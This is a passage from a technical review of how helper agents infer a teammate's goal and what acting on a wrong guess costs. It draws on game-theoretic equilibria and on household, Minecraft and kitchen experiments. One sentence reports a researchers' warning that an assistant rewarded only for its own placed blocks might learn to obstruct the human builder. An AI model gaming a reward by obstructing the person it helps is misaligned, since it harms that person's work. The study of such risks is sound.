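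Inferring the teammate's plan along with its goal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did, reduces this error because one plan then accounts for many steps. But the same problem occurs over longer periods when a teammate has a lasting bias, such as underestimating every day how long a job takes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated mistakes cause errors in methods that assume random slips, because a bias doesn't average out as random slips would.

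Teammates' choices can also depend on each other. If three people follow a fourth through a door, the agent has seen one decision rather than four. Dependence can instead make teammates act differently. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two players always choose different actions, and the two possible arrangements are equally likely. A method that keeps a separate belief about each player correctly finds that each chooses either action half the time, but it then gives a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur.

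### A teammate who has the task wrong

An agent can be right about what its teammate is trying to do and still be wrong about the task, because it assumes that the teammate knows the task. Suppose a supervisor moves a delivery from room 3 to room 5, but the teammate doesn't hear about the change and carries the boxes to room 3. The agent watches the teammate, becomes 99% sure that the boxes belong in room 3, and helps.

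If the agent initially considered the rooms equally likely and allowed a 10% chance that its teammate was misinformed about which room was the right one, its confidence that room 3 was right would never exceed 90%. Further trips to room 3 could make the agent more certain about where the teammate is going, but not about whether that is the right room. It would need other evidence, such as a label on the boxes or a complaint from someone in room 5.

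Recent research deals mainly with people who are mistaken about the situation. *MindHelper* (2026) tests whether a robot notices that someone has an outdated belief, such as where an object is. The robot should speak up only if the false belief is blocking the person's progress. *BASIS* (2026) gives language models requests that rest on a false belief, so the models have to work out what the user actually needs. It compares the models' solutions with and without an instruction to infer the belief first. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant infers both a person's current cognitive state and the lasting limits that bias their beliefs.

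These methods help an agent avoid misreading a person who, for example, walks to an empty cupboard because they think the cups are there. But the agent still treats what the person wants as the right goal. If a teammate is mistaken about the task itself, an agent that models the teammate's beliefs better only learns more precisely what the teammate thinks the task is.

### When the teammate goes along with the mistake

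An agent's wrong guess can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a newcomer is helping a librarian shelve books. The librarian wants them sorted by author, but the newcomer guesses by subject and starts shelving them that way. Putting everything back would take more effort than continuing, so the librarian goes along with it 80% of the time. A librarian who really wanted the books sorted by subject would go along with it 90% of the time.

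The newcomer doesn't consider its own influence. It assumes that a librarian who wanted the books sorted by author would continue by subject only 20% of the time. In the first five rounds, the librarian goes along four times and once moves some books back. The newcomer's odds for sorting by subject are

(0.9 ÷ 0.2)^4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 51 to 1,

or 98%. The correct calculation is

(0.9 ÷ 0.8)^4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.8 to 1,

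or 44%, so these five rounds are actually slight evidence for sorting by author. If the librarian continues in this way, the newcomer becomes more and more certain.

Melo and Sardinha's newcomer also has a partner who adapts to its purchases, but it expects the partner to adapt under either task, so the adaptation doesn't change the odds it gives each task. An agent risks becoming confident in the wrong task when a teammate accommodates it and it doesn't expect the teammate to. Teammates may accommodate most when they are unsure themselves. *More Than Irrational* assumes that people tend to accept a suggested action when uncertain and rely on their own judgement when confident. An unsure teammate's agreement is therefore particularly weak evidence that the agent has inferred the right task.

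### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Every player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently.

If the librarian always goes along with shelving by subject, the newcomer can be in this position. It correctly believes that the librarian will continue by subject, but wrongly believes that the librarian would object to shelving by author. It never shelves by author, so it never discovers the mistake. The librarian may have a similar false belief, for instance that the newcomer would be offended by a correction, and each sees the behaviour they expect.

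Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare two effects of false beliefs about untried actions. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to work may try it, and the results will show that it was wrong. But when a false belief discourages people from trying something better, they may never get the evidence that would correct it. Similarly, if a mistaken helper tries a new kind of help that the team doesn't need, somebody may react, but a false belief that keeps the helper doing the same thing is much harder to discover.

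Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine assumed that players use what they know about each other's payoffs, which rules out some false beliefs that could otherwise survive. A player who knows what the others want can often predict how they would respond to something new. This is little help to an agent that doesn't know the task, because it is still trying to infer the payoffs.

### When the data depend on the mistake

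A self-confirming equilibrium only requires that players' beliefs fit what they see. If the newcomer expects the librarian to go along 90% of the time and the librarian does so 80% of the time, the newcomer's belief doesn't quite fit. Esponda and Pouzo cover such cases with *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which combines Berk's result with the standard idea of equilibrium in games. Each player still does what is best given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to be the closest available to the truth, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The measure weights each action by how often the player takes it, so what would happen after an action they never take doesn't count.

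The library example has two such equilibria. While the newcomer shelves by subject, the librarian goes along 80% of the time. The newcomer would expect 90% if the task were to sort by subject and 20% if it were to sort by author. Since 80% is much closer to 90%, it keeps believing the task is to sort by subject. If it had started by shelving by author, the librarian would have gone along at least as often, and the newcomer would have become confident in the right task. The newcomer can therefore become certain of either task with the same librarian, depending on its first guess.

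Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the feedback makes the behaviour itself more extreme. An instructor sees a student's performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees the next one. The two performances are independent, so a better one is likely to follow an unusually bad one whatever the instructor says. The instructor doesn't allow for this. Students improve on average after criticism and get worse after praise, so the instructor concludes that criticism works.

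The instructor then starts to criticise some above-average performances too, although this harms the instructor's reputation, and bigger lies harm it more. If the harm is 2 for each standard deviation above average, the instructor in equilibrium criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average. This means criticising 81% of students, whereas an instructor who understood the effect would criticise 50%. Praise then seems very harmful, because the instructor gives it only after performances well above average, and the next performance is on average about 1.4 standard deviations worse.

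A wrong model doesn't always lead to a stable wrong belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle down at all. In another of their examples, a monopolist with a slightly wrong idea of demand can charge either 2 or 10. Sales at each price make the other look better, so the monopolist can't settle on either. Their theory of learning also assumes that players believe their environment is stable and ignore how their actions affect what others do later. Real teammates may get tired of accommodating a helper, which would break the loop.

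### When are the beliefs right, and when do wrong ones still work?

Albrecht and colleagues give conditions under which an agent that has a list of possible teammate behaviours and updates its belief by Bayes' rule will eventually predict the teammate's future actions to any desired accuracy. The true behaviour has to be on the list, the teammate has to stick to it, and every behaviour on the list has to start with a probability above zero.

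The agent may still never learn which behaviour is the true one. In one of their examples, a teammate cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent did not, the teammate stops cooperating forever with a probability of either 10% or 50%, depending on its type. Suppose the agent starts at even odds, fails to cooperate once, and the teammate stops immediately. The agent's belief in the 50% type rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% and stays there, because both types now behave identically. If the teammate was the 10% type, the agent will favour the wrong type forever while predicting every later action correctly.

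The result fails if the teammate changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent considers two types, one that always chooses action A and one that always chooses B, and the teammate switches between them. Once the teammate has chosen both actions, both types have a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can no longer update the agent's beliefs. Albrecht and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities of the observed actions under each type instead of multiplying them. This handles the switching teammate but can cause other errors. If the teammate always chooses A, and the alternative is a type that chooses A or B at random, the agent's belief in the correct type never rises above two thirds. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding gives the right answer if, in the long run, the types almost never choose the same action and hardly act at random.

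An agent can sometimes complete its task even if none of the behaviours on its list is the true one. In another example from the same paper, the agent has to choose the same action as its teammate, who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two behaviours: always right, and a repeating pattern of left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent completes the task by then whatever it believes. If its only hypothesis is that the teammate alternates starting with right, it chooses the opposite action in every round, each time expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list *critical*, because the agent can get stuck in a cycle where it believes it is about to finish and never does.

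Language models also make good choices with partly wrong beliefs. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), models filled in a table of beliefs for a story and, separately, chose a source at 218 decision points. A GPT model chose correctly 183 times, and in 70 of those cases its table contained at least one mistake. A choice may depend on only one entry in the table, so errors elsewhere don't affect it. A Gemini model made far fewer mistakes in its tables, but at 26 points it filled in the whole table correctly and still chose wrongly.

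Albrecht and colleagues work out when a wrong list is good enough for their own agent. An agent that is not caught in a trap can finish the task if it chooses only actions from which completion is really possible. It is as likely to finish by any given time as an agent that knows the truth if, in corresponding situations, both have the same chances of moving to each kind of next situation. As long as these chances match, the list can be completely wrong about why the teammate acts as it does. A designer can check this with existing software, but the check requires knowing how the real teammates behave, so an agent that has just met a stranger can't use it.

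Their guarantees also apply to an agent that is unsure only about its teammates. It knows its own payoffs and can recognise when the task is complete, so a wrong belief about its teammates can delay or trap it but can't change what it is trying to achieve. An agent that has inferred the task may be wrong about the task as well. For example, it could put the last book on the wrong shelf, as it had planned, and conclude that the task is complete.

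## What happens when a helper acts on a goal it has guessed?

A helper that guesses the wrong goal can do several kinds of damage. Suppose someone is laying the table for lunch, and a robot thinks they are washing up. If the robot looks for dirty pans, it wastes its own effort, and the person loses only the help they could have had. If it takes plates off the table or blocks the cupboard, it obstructs the person, who must then fetch the plates back or stop the robot. If it puts a wooden salad bowl through a hot dishwasher cycle and cracks it, the damage can't be undone.

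Most experiments with helpers record how long the task took. That single number combines wasted effort, obstruction and correction, and it leaves out damage such as a cracked bowl unless the task depends on the bowl.

### Watching once, then helping

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tests a helper, Bob, in simulated apartments. Bob watches a simulated person, Alice, do a household task once. He then joins her in a different apartment and has to help her finish the same task sooner. Each goal is a list of two to eight conditions on where things should end up, such as two plates on the dinner table. The conditions come from one of five activities: laying the table, putting away groceries, preparing a meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack. Alice and Bob have 250 steps to finish.

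Bob guesses the goal using a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations, and he doesn't revise his guess once he starts helping. On 100 new tasks, 85% of the conditions in his guesses were correct, and the guesses included 96% of the true conditions. By chance, both figures would be under 10%.

The researchers gave the same planning program the inferred goal, the true goal or a random goal. It helped most when given the true goal and was still clearly useful with the inferred goal, but with a random goal it made things worse than if Alice had worked alone. Only the helper with the true goal also used Alice's plan to avoid doing the same job as her, so its lead over the helper with the inferred goal overstates the benefit of knowing the goal.

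### Why a capable helper can do more harm

When Bob's goal was random, he often undid what Alice had done. Puig and colleagues found conflicts between them in 40% of episodes, and in 65% of those in which Alice was putting away groceries or preparing a meal.

The list of possible goals suggests why those two activities suffered most. Cupcakes, apples, pudding, juice and wine belong in the fridge if Alice is putting away groceries, on the dinner table if she is preparing a meal, and on the coffee table if she is reading. A helper with either of the wrong goals would carry her food to the wrong place. Plates and glasses have only two possible destinations, the table and the dishwasher. A helper mostly wastes its own effort if its wrong goal involves different objects from Alice's, but it works against her if the goal involves the same objects in a different place. An agent that infers its goal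 from what a partner picks up will tend to get the objects right, so its mistakes may often be of the second, more harmful kind.

A helper has to be good at pursuing its goal to undo someone's work again and again. Puig and colleagues also tested a Bob who took a random action at every step. He made no significant difference to Alice's results, and sometimes even helped, because he opened cupboards and she could then see inside. Similarly, the random picker in the ATPO experiments kept switching between policies, so it rarely pursued any wrong goal for long.

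### How people worked around a wrong helper

In a second experiment, 12 people took Alice's place in 90 trials, each with one of three helpers, two that used inferred goals and one that used random goals. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated Alice. People also rated how much the helper knew, how useful it was and whether they trusted it, and these ratings agreed with the objective scores.

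With the random-goal helper, though, people finished the task more often than the simulated Alice did. In one trial, Bob's goal was to put a wine glass in the dishwasher, while Alice's was to put it on the dinner table. The simulated Alice got stuck moving the glass back each time Bob moved it. A human player noticed the conflict, did everything else first, and then put the glass on the table.

This is encouraging, since experiments with simulated partners can exaggerate the damage. But the rules also helped, because an episode ended successfully as soon as every condition held at once. The person only had to get the glass onto the table for a moment, whereas in a real kitchen Bob would have taken it away again. The workaround also takes effort that finishing time doesn't fully measure, because the person has to keep track of what the helper is likely to ruin.

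### When a positive average hides failures

The researchers also made the tasks harder by combining conditions from two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Bob's network had not been trained on such combinations. Now only 68% of the conditions he guessed were correct, and he guessed only 64% of the true conditions.

Alice working alone finished 95.4% of these tasks within the time limit. With Bob's help, she finished 88.6%, so the failure rate rose from 4.6% to 11.4%. Yet the average speedup was still positive, at 0.21. *Speedup* compares the two finishing times:

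speedup = steps Alice needs alone ÷ steps she needs with help − 1.

A speedup of 1 means that help halved the time. Speedup can rise far above 1 but can never fall below −1, so a positive average can occur even when the helper costs time overall. Suppose Alice needs 100 steps alone, 50 with a helper who guesses right, and 200 with one who guesses wrong. A right guess scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5. If the helper is right half the time, the average speedup is 0.25, but the average task takes 125 steps, 25 more than Alice needs alone.

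Puig and colleagues blame the weaker results on the less accurate guesses. That is plausible, but they did not report how a helper that knew the true goal did on the combined tasks, and some failures may have had other causes. For instance, Bob planned which objects to move but not the exact path he would walk, so he sometimes stood in Alice's way even when he had guessed her goal correctly.

### Helping while still guessing

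In the 2021 test, Bob could watch a complete demonstration before he had to act. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the demonstration, so the helper had to work out the goal while Alice was pursuing it. The helper could see the whole apartment and all her actions. The 661 possible goals differed in the objects, how many of each, and where they should go.

NOPA starts with 20 guesses about the goal from a neural network. For each guess, a planner predicts what Alice will do in the next 15 steps. NOPA drops a guess when she does something that isn't in its plan. It gets 20 new guesses from the network when none are left or the 15 steps are over, so a goal it has dropped can return.

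The network makes its guesses by comparing the apartment now with how it looked at the start, without any record of who moved what. If the helper has wrongly put a plate on the coffee table, the plate may count as evidence of what Alice wants in the next guesses, much as the newcomer in the library produced its own evidence. Checking the guesses against Alice's actions should limit this. When Puig and colleagues removed that check, the helper did significantly worse, though they did not test whether its own changes had led to wrong guesses.

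To decide what to do, NOPA scores each possible contribution, such as putting one more plate on the table:

score = p × (Alice's steps − helper's steps) − helper's steps − 5 × extra changes to the apartment.

Here p is the share of guesses in which the contribution is useful, and the bracketed term is set to zero if the helper would be slower than Alice. If a contribution appears in a guessed goal but not in any of the 15-step predictions, NOPA assumes Alice would need 100 steps to get to it. Leaving things as they are scores zero.

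Suppose the helper needs 20 steps to bring a plate, Alice isn't about to bring it herself, and the plate counts as one extra change. The score is then 80p − 25, which is positive if p is above 31%, so the helper may bring the plate when only 7 of its 20 guesses call for it. This can be sensible if an unwanted plate does little harm. But the formula has no separate term for the trouble of removing the plate. The closest term is the penalty for extra changes, which is the same whether the plate is in a harmless corner or in Alice's way.

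If it isn't clear which table the plates are for, NOPA can hand them to Alice instead of choosing a table. It can also put an object back when it infers that nobody needs it.

### What the online helpers cost and saved

Puig and colleagues compared the helpers on 100 episodes in two unfamiliar apartments. A helper that knew the true goal achieved an average speedup of 1.29. NOPA outperformed every other helper that didn't know the goal, including one that used only its most probable guess, one that kept a random goal throughout, and one that chose whatever was useful for the largest number of goals, regardless of what Alice had done.

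The advantage over the single-guess helper was larger when the researchers trained the network on 300 recorded episodes instead of 6,000. This fits the idea that committing to one guess is most harmful when the guess is poor. CASPER, a more recent assistant, uses a large pretrained model to infer what a person operating a robot is trying to do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) objects that CASPER also commits to one guess instead of keeping several.

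The researchers also tested NOPA without the penalty for extra changes, so it no longer returned unneeded objects. This version was only marginally slower, but it caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment. Measuring only finishing time would therefore have shown almost no difference between a helper that puts back objects it moved by mistake and one that leaves them out.

Ten people then played Alice in 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. The ranking was the same as in the simulation, and NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated Alice. But with ten trials per condition, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

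### Building a house without seeing the plan

Both household tests had a fairly short list of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested an assistant in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. A person sees the design of a house and starts building it, and the assistant has to help without seeing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, too many for the assistant to hold a separate belief about each, so it uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position.

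The team earns 1 point for each correct change to the building, whether placing or removing a block, and loses 1 point for each incorrect change. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, easily learned to build houses when it knew the design, but learned to do almost nothing when it didn't. Early in training, it put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to avoid losing points by not building.

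AssistanceZero separates predicting the design from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts the blocks and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to choose actions that should earn the most points. The table compares its results with a simulated builder to those of two assistants that learned by imitation. One imitates a person building, but only when it is confident about what that person would do next. The other imitates an expert human assistant.

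| Assistant | Builder's actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitates a builder | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The imitating assistants did little harm only because they did so little work. AssistanceZero saved the builder about 27% of the work. Some of this help needs hardly any knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the builder has marked its outline, but decorations depend on details it may be unable to guess.

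Training worked well only when the simulated builder resembled a real one. In the first three minutes, real participants completed 25% of a house, a simulated builder that combined imitation with planning completed 26%, and one trained by PPO completed 79%. Assistants that trained with near-perfect builders did worst across the simulated partners. They had learned to interpret actions as if builders hardly ever make mistakes, which is the same error as in the example of the hurried worker and the red parts.

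### The human study

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitates a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced Minecraft player. The order of these four rounds varied because people get faster when they repeat a build. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the imitating assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the experienced player 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

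Nobody tested an assistant that could see the design, so the study doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from not knowing the goal. Because the expert couldn't see the design either, the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert must come from how well each worked out the design, how well each acted on it, or how pleasant each was to build with.

The participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the person broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. How much work it takes to correct a mistake depends heavily on this kind of response, because the person would otherwise have had to break every extra block.

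The number of actions also includes corrections, since breaking a wrong block counts as an action. This makes it a better measure of net benefit than the share of the house that the assistant built, but it doesn't separate help from damage. An assistant that saves 60 actions and causes 20 corrections gets the same result as one that saves 40 and causes none, although most people would probably rather work with the second.

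Laidlaw and colleagues mention that training could also create a risk of obstruction. To give PPO a clearer signal, they tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed correctly itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

### What do language-model agents add?

Several recent studies of related problems do not test task inference. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a maze to solve together, with half of the map hidden from each. Many of the 32 models did much worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Both partners knew the rules and knew they had to find a route to the marked goal, so the difficulty was in sharing information and agreeing on moves. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad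 Hoc Teamwork Collaboration*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had a robot join an unfamiliar team, but the robot knew that the goal was to tidy up and exchanged messages with its teammates.

Other studies hide the goal but only check whether the model identifies it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a language model receives a person's plan and can ask unlimited questions, which a second language model answers on the person's behalf. The first model succeeds if it identifies exactly which results of the plan the person wanted. The study does not test what happens when a model acts on a wrong answer.

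*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) is closer to helping, because its agents respond to a partner's indirect instructions. With a prompt that included worked examples of reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy in inferring the partner's intention did not differ significantly from that of human participants. With another prompt, it did worse than they did. Agents based on Gemma-3-27B struggled with indirect instructions under both prompts. In one scenario, the partner asked for a red key, and under either prompt some agents handed it over without acknowledging that the partner's next step was to retrieve a gem. The partner gets less help because of this mistake but isn't obstructed. Much of the evidence about the partner's intention comes from the instructions, so the result may not hold for agents that only watch.

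Two studies from 2026 have the helper infer an unstated goal from behaviour. Besides its tests of outdated beliefs, *MindHelper* includes tasks in which a person searches for something or repeatedly fails at an action, and the robot must complete the missing step. Unnecessary help counts as an error here too. In *MindZero*, a person wants to put two blocks of particular colours together, and the helper has to update its guess at every step. A late guess leaves little time to help, while a wrong early guess can waste time if the helper works towards the wrong pair and then has to change course. *MindZero* measures helpfulness by speedup, which falls in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show whether a helper was overcautious or rash.

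Programming assistants are a more familiar example. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a user who accepts a large block of code from an assistant, then spends time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The paper proposes training the assistant to increase what the user can go on to achieve, without assuming a particular goal. This raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt in simulations where a language model acted as the programmer, and human programmers preferred the resulting assistant to a baseline.

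In NOPA's experiments, by contrast, the helper that chose whatever suited the most goals achieved only a low speedup. The two results are not directly comparable, because NOPA's goal-free helper ignored everything Alice had done, while a code suggestion continues what the programmer has already written. A programmer can also reject a suggestion before it changes anything, whereas Alice finds out about a misplaced plate only after the helper has moved it.

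There is less evidence on confidence. The models Gusmão and colleagues tested were overconfident early on, but they only named a goal and did not act as helpers.

### How accurate does a guess have to be?

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured most directly how much a wrong belief hurts a team, by giving a coordinating agent false beliefs. These beliefs concerned hidden facts about individual teammates, such as which signalling convention one of them uses, and not the team's task. Still, their basic calculation applies to any guess that a helper acts on.

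They set the benefit to 0 for a coordinator that doesn't act on any beliefs, and to 1 for one that acts on true beliefs. If the coordinator is right with probability a, and acting on a wrong belief contributes L, then on average

benefit = a + (1 − a) × L.

When a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, L is −1, and the helper has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. If a wrong action does three times as much harm, the helper has to be right more than 75% of the time, and if nine times as much, more than 90%. A helper that is right 89% of the time would therefore be useful when a wrong action does three times as much harm (a benefit of 0.89 − 0.11 × 3 = 0.56) but harmful when it does nine times as much (0.89 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10).

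The experiments covered assigning workers to tasks, gathering food on a grid, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. In all three, the accuracy needed to break even rose with the cost of a wrong action. In the first two, it stayed the same for errors that could not lead to the costly event. Beaumaster and Schrater preregistered 73 predictions for these and related tests, of which 48 held, 3 held in part and 21 failed, so the theory is useful but far from reliable in detail.

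They also tested four Claude models and one GPT model, and found that accuracy did not reliably predict whether a model helped the team. In Hanabi, a rule that approves any model above a certain accuracy let through some that harmed the team. In task assignment, some models that the rule rejected helped the team, because their mistakes were rarely the kind that does much harm.

Several copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team that uses a second copy to check the first one's guess about the task may gain little protection. Suppose two helpers are each wrong 20% of the time, and the team fails only if both are wrong. It fails 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together. The error rate on teammates about whom there was some evidence was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers all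 misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, although with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

### Which costs do the experiments measure?

| Study | Wasted effort | Obstruction | Irreversible change | Partner's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch-And-Help* | Part of finishing time | Share of episodes with conflicts | Not measured | Part of finishing time |
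| *NOPA* | Part of finishing time | Part of finishing time | Counts unnecessary changes, but the helper can reverse them | Part of finishing time |
| *AssistanceZero* | Low share of the house built by the assistant | Part of the builder's actions | None, as players can remove any block | Part of the builder's actions |
| Beaumaster and Schrater | Part of the team's score | Part of the team's score | Lost lives in Hanabi | Not measured separately |

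Mistakes do little lasting harm in the household and building experiments. A player can carry a plate back to the cupboard, and in Minecraft both players have unlimited blocks. The results may therefore make acting on an early guess look safer than it would be for a robot that cuts wood or a program that deletes files. In Hanabi, by contrast, a team can't win back a life it has lost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' gem maze, where a key works only once, would also be suitable for testing guesses that lead to irreversible mistakes if a helper could use the keys.

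Few studies isolate the effect of confidence in a wrong goal. The random-goal helper in *Watch-And-Help* comes close, since it treats its goal as certain, but a random goal can be much further from the truth than an inferred one. Beaumaster and Schrater control errors precisely, but those errors are not about the task. In the other experiments, a helper that does badly may have been confidently wrong, unsure for too long, or clumsy. To separate these causes, researchers could give two helpers the same wrong guess, with a probability of 60% in one and 99% in the other, and measure how much work each undoes before its partner stops it.

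## What if the teammates are not all working on the same thing?

Most of the methods described so far look for one task that the whole team shares. Such a method can become confident in one task even when the members are working on different ones. Suppose two people in a workshop are building a table and two others are building a shelf. A newcomer considers only two hypotheses, that everyone is building the table or that everyone is building the shelf. Each action by a table builder is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, and each action by a shelf builder is three times as likely under the second. After 12 actions by the table builders and 8 by the shelf builders, the odds for the table are 3^12 ÷ 3^8 = 81 to 1. The newcomer is now 99% sure that everyone is building the table, only because the table builders have acted more often, and it may take planks that the shelf builders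 need.

### One task, divided among the team

Even a team with a single task usually divides it, so a newcomer who knows that the team is making a salad still has to find out who is chopping the lettuce. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this problem, called Bayesian Delegation, and tests it in simulated kitchens where two or three cooks know the recipe and can see everything but cannot communicate.

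Each hypothesis is an *allocation*, which assigns every cook to a sub-task. Two cooks and two sub-tasks give four allocations, two in which the cooks work on different sub-tasks and two in which they work on the same one. The prior rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato before it has been chopped, and gives more weight to allocations that take less time. The agent then updates its belief by inverse planning, using the softmax probability of every cook's actions.

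Suppose the four allocations start out equally likely, and the softmax rule has the same values as in the corridor (β = 1, and a step in the right direction is worth 1 more than a step in the wrong one). The teammate takes two steps towards the tomato, and the newcomer takes two towards the lettuce. Two steps multiply the odds by e² = 7.4, so there is an 88% probability that the teammate is working on the tomato, and the same probability that the newcomer is working on the lettuce. The allocation with the teammate on the tomato and the newcomer on the lettuce therefore has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%. The two allocations in which they share a sub-task have a probability of about 10% each, and the allocation with the roles swapped has a probability of about 1%.

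The newcomer infers its own role from its own steps, ignoring what it privately knows it was trying to do. All the cooks reason only from what everyone can see, which helps them arrive at the same allocation of sub-tasks. The newcomer then acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation puts it on the same sub-task as another cook, it plans as if it controlled both of them and then does its own part. This lets the cooks pass food across a counter that divides the kitchen.

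The table shows the average number of steps to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100, when all the cooks in a kitchen used the same method.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates, but starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Does what it can finish soonest, ignoring the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

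With two cooks, learning from behaviour saved only 2.3 steps, which could be chance, given standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6. Most of the improvement came from a sensible initial guess about who should do what. Learning mattered more with three cooks. It also mattered for making salad in a divided kitchen, where the cooks can combine the ingredients in three orders but must agree on one.

Wang and colleagues also paired cooks that used different methods. A cook that never shares a sub-task needed 71.6 steps with a partner of the same kind and 59.1 with a Bayesian Delegation partner. It did almost as well with the partner that starts with equal probabilities (59.9) and the one that never updates (60.4). All three partners can plan for a shared sub-task, which seems to have helped much more than inferring what the other cook was doing. Better evidence for the inference comes from 45 people who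 watched six scenes and judged which sub-task each cook was working on. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements more closely than the other four methods.

The method cannot detect when an agent has finished its own part of a shared sub-task. A cook who has passed the lettuce across the counter should move on to something else, but the sub-task isn't complete until the other cook has chopped it. Every allocation also assigns every cook to some part of the recipe, so the method would treat a cook who is looking for their phone as working poorly on one of the sub-tasks.

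Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues (2019), in *ATSIS*, divided the pursuit game in a similar way, into four sub-tasks, each to occupy one side of the prey. For each side, the agent checks whether a teammate's last move was a best move towards it, treating everyone else as standing still. One move often fits several sides, so the agent uses a POMDP to choose its own side under uncertainty. If its three teammates are heading for the left side with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, the chance that at least one is heading there is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 69%.

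The agent prefers sides that nobody else is likely to take, and sides that it is well placed to reach. In the main experiments, it valued each additional side the team covered at 30 points, and its own suitability for a side at 4 to 16 points. It would therefore choose the side it suited best over the side it suited worst, unless its best side was at least 40 percentage points more likely to be taken already.

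Chen and colleagues describe ATSIS as working without models of its teammates. It needs no library of such models, but it does assume that teammates make the best move towards their side, which is itself a simple model. Chen and colleagues also assume that a teammate's next sub-task is equally likely to be any of the four, whatever it was doing before. Taken literally, this makes the belief about a teammate's sub-task depend only on its latest move. That suits teammates who often switch sides, but it ignores older evidence.

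ATSIS, which needs no library of teammate models, did better than PLASTIC–Model when the library was wrong. Chen and colleagues gave PLASTIC a model of teammates who make way for others, then paired it with teammates who go to the nearest free side. ATSIS caught the prey in 27.3 steps on average and PLASTIC in 31.0. The real gap was larger, because these averages leave out episodes of more than 250 steps. PLASTIC had many of these, and most never ended because its agent kept waiting for teammates to make way. PLASTIC did well when it had the right model. But when it had to learn one from scratch, ATSIS remained better until PLASTIC had observed its teammates for 1,200 to 1,600 steps, which took up to almost half an hour at PLASTIC's speed.

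An agent can also fail by giving way to its teammates too readily. In one test, the prey stood still and the teammates took each other's positions into account. Even with an accurate model of these teammates and the main settings, 112 of 1,000 episodes lasted more than 250 steps. In these episodes, the agent and its teammates gave way to each other at the same moment, then moved back at the same moment. This rarely happened when the prey moved.

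### Several teams at once

In the workshop, the newcomer has to work out who is working together and what each group is building. Four people can be divided into groups in 15 ways and ten people in 115,975 ways, and each group could have any of the goals on the list.

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) studied a small version of this problem with an observer who doesn't take part. Four simulated agents form two teams of two, and each team has its own workspace with seven blocks. A team's goal is a tower of two, three or four blocks in a set order, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible towers. The four agents can pair up in three ways, and each pair could have either workspace, so there are 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 complete hypotheses about the teams, their workspaces and their goals.

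The observer's teammate model is a neural network trained to build any of the towers as part of any team. The observer scores a possible team and goal by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the network gives to the observed actions. One team's score doesn't depend on the other's goal, so for each division into teams, the observer can find each team's best goal separately, comparing 1,092 + 1,092 scores instead of 1,092 × 1,092 combinations. It skips any division whose best goals would not make the current top ten.

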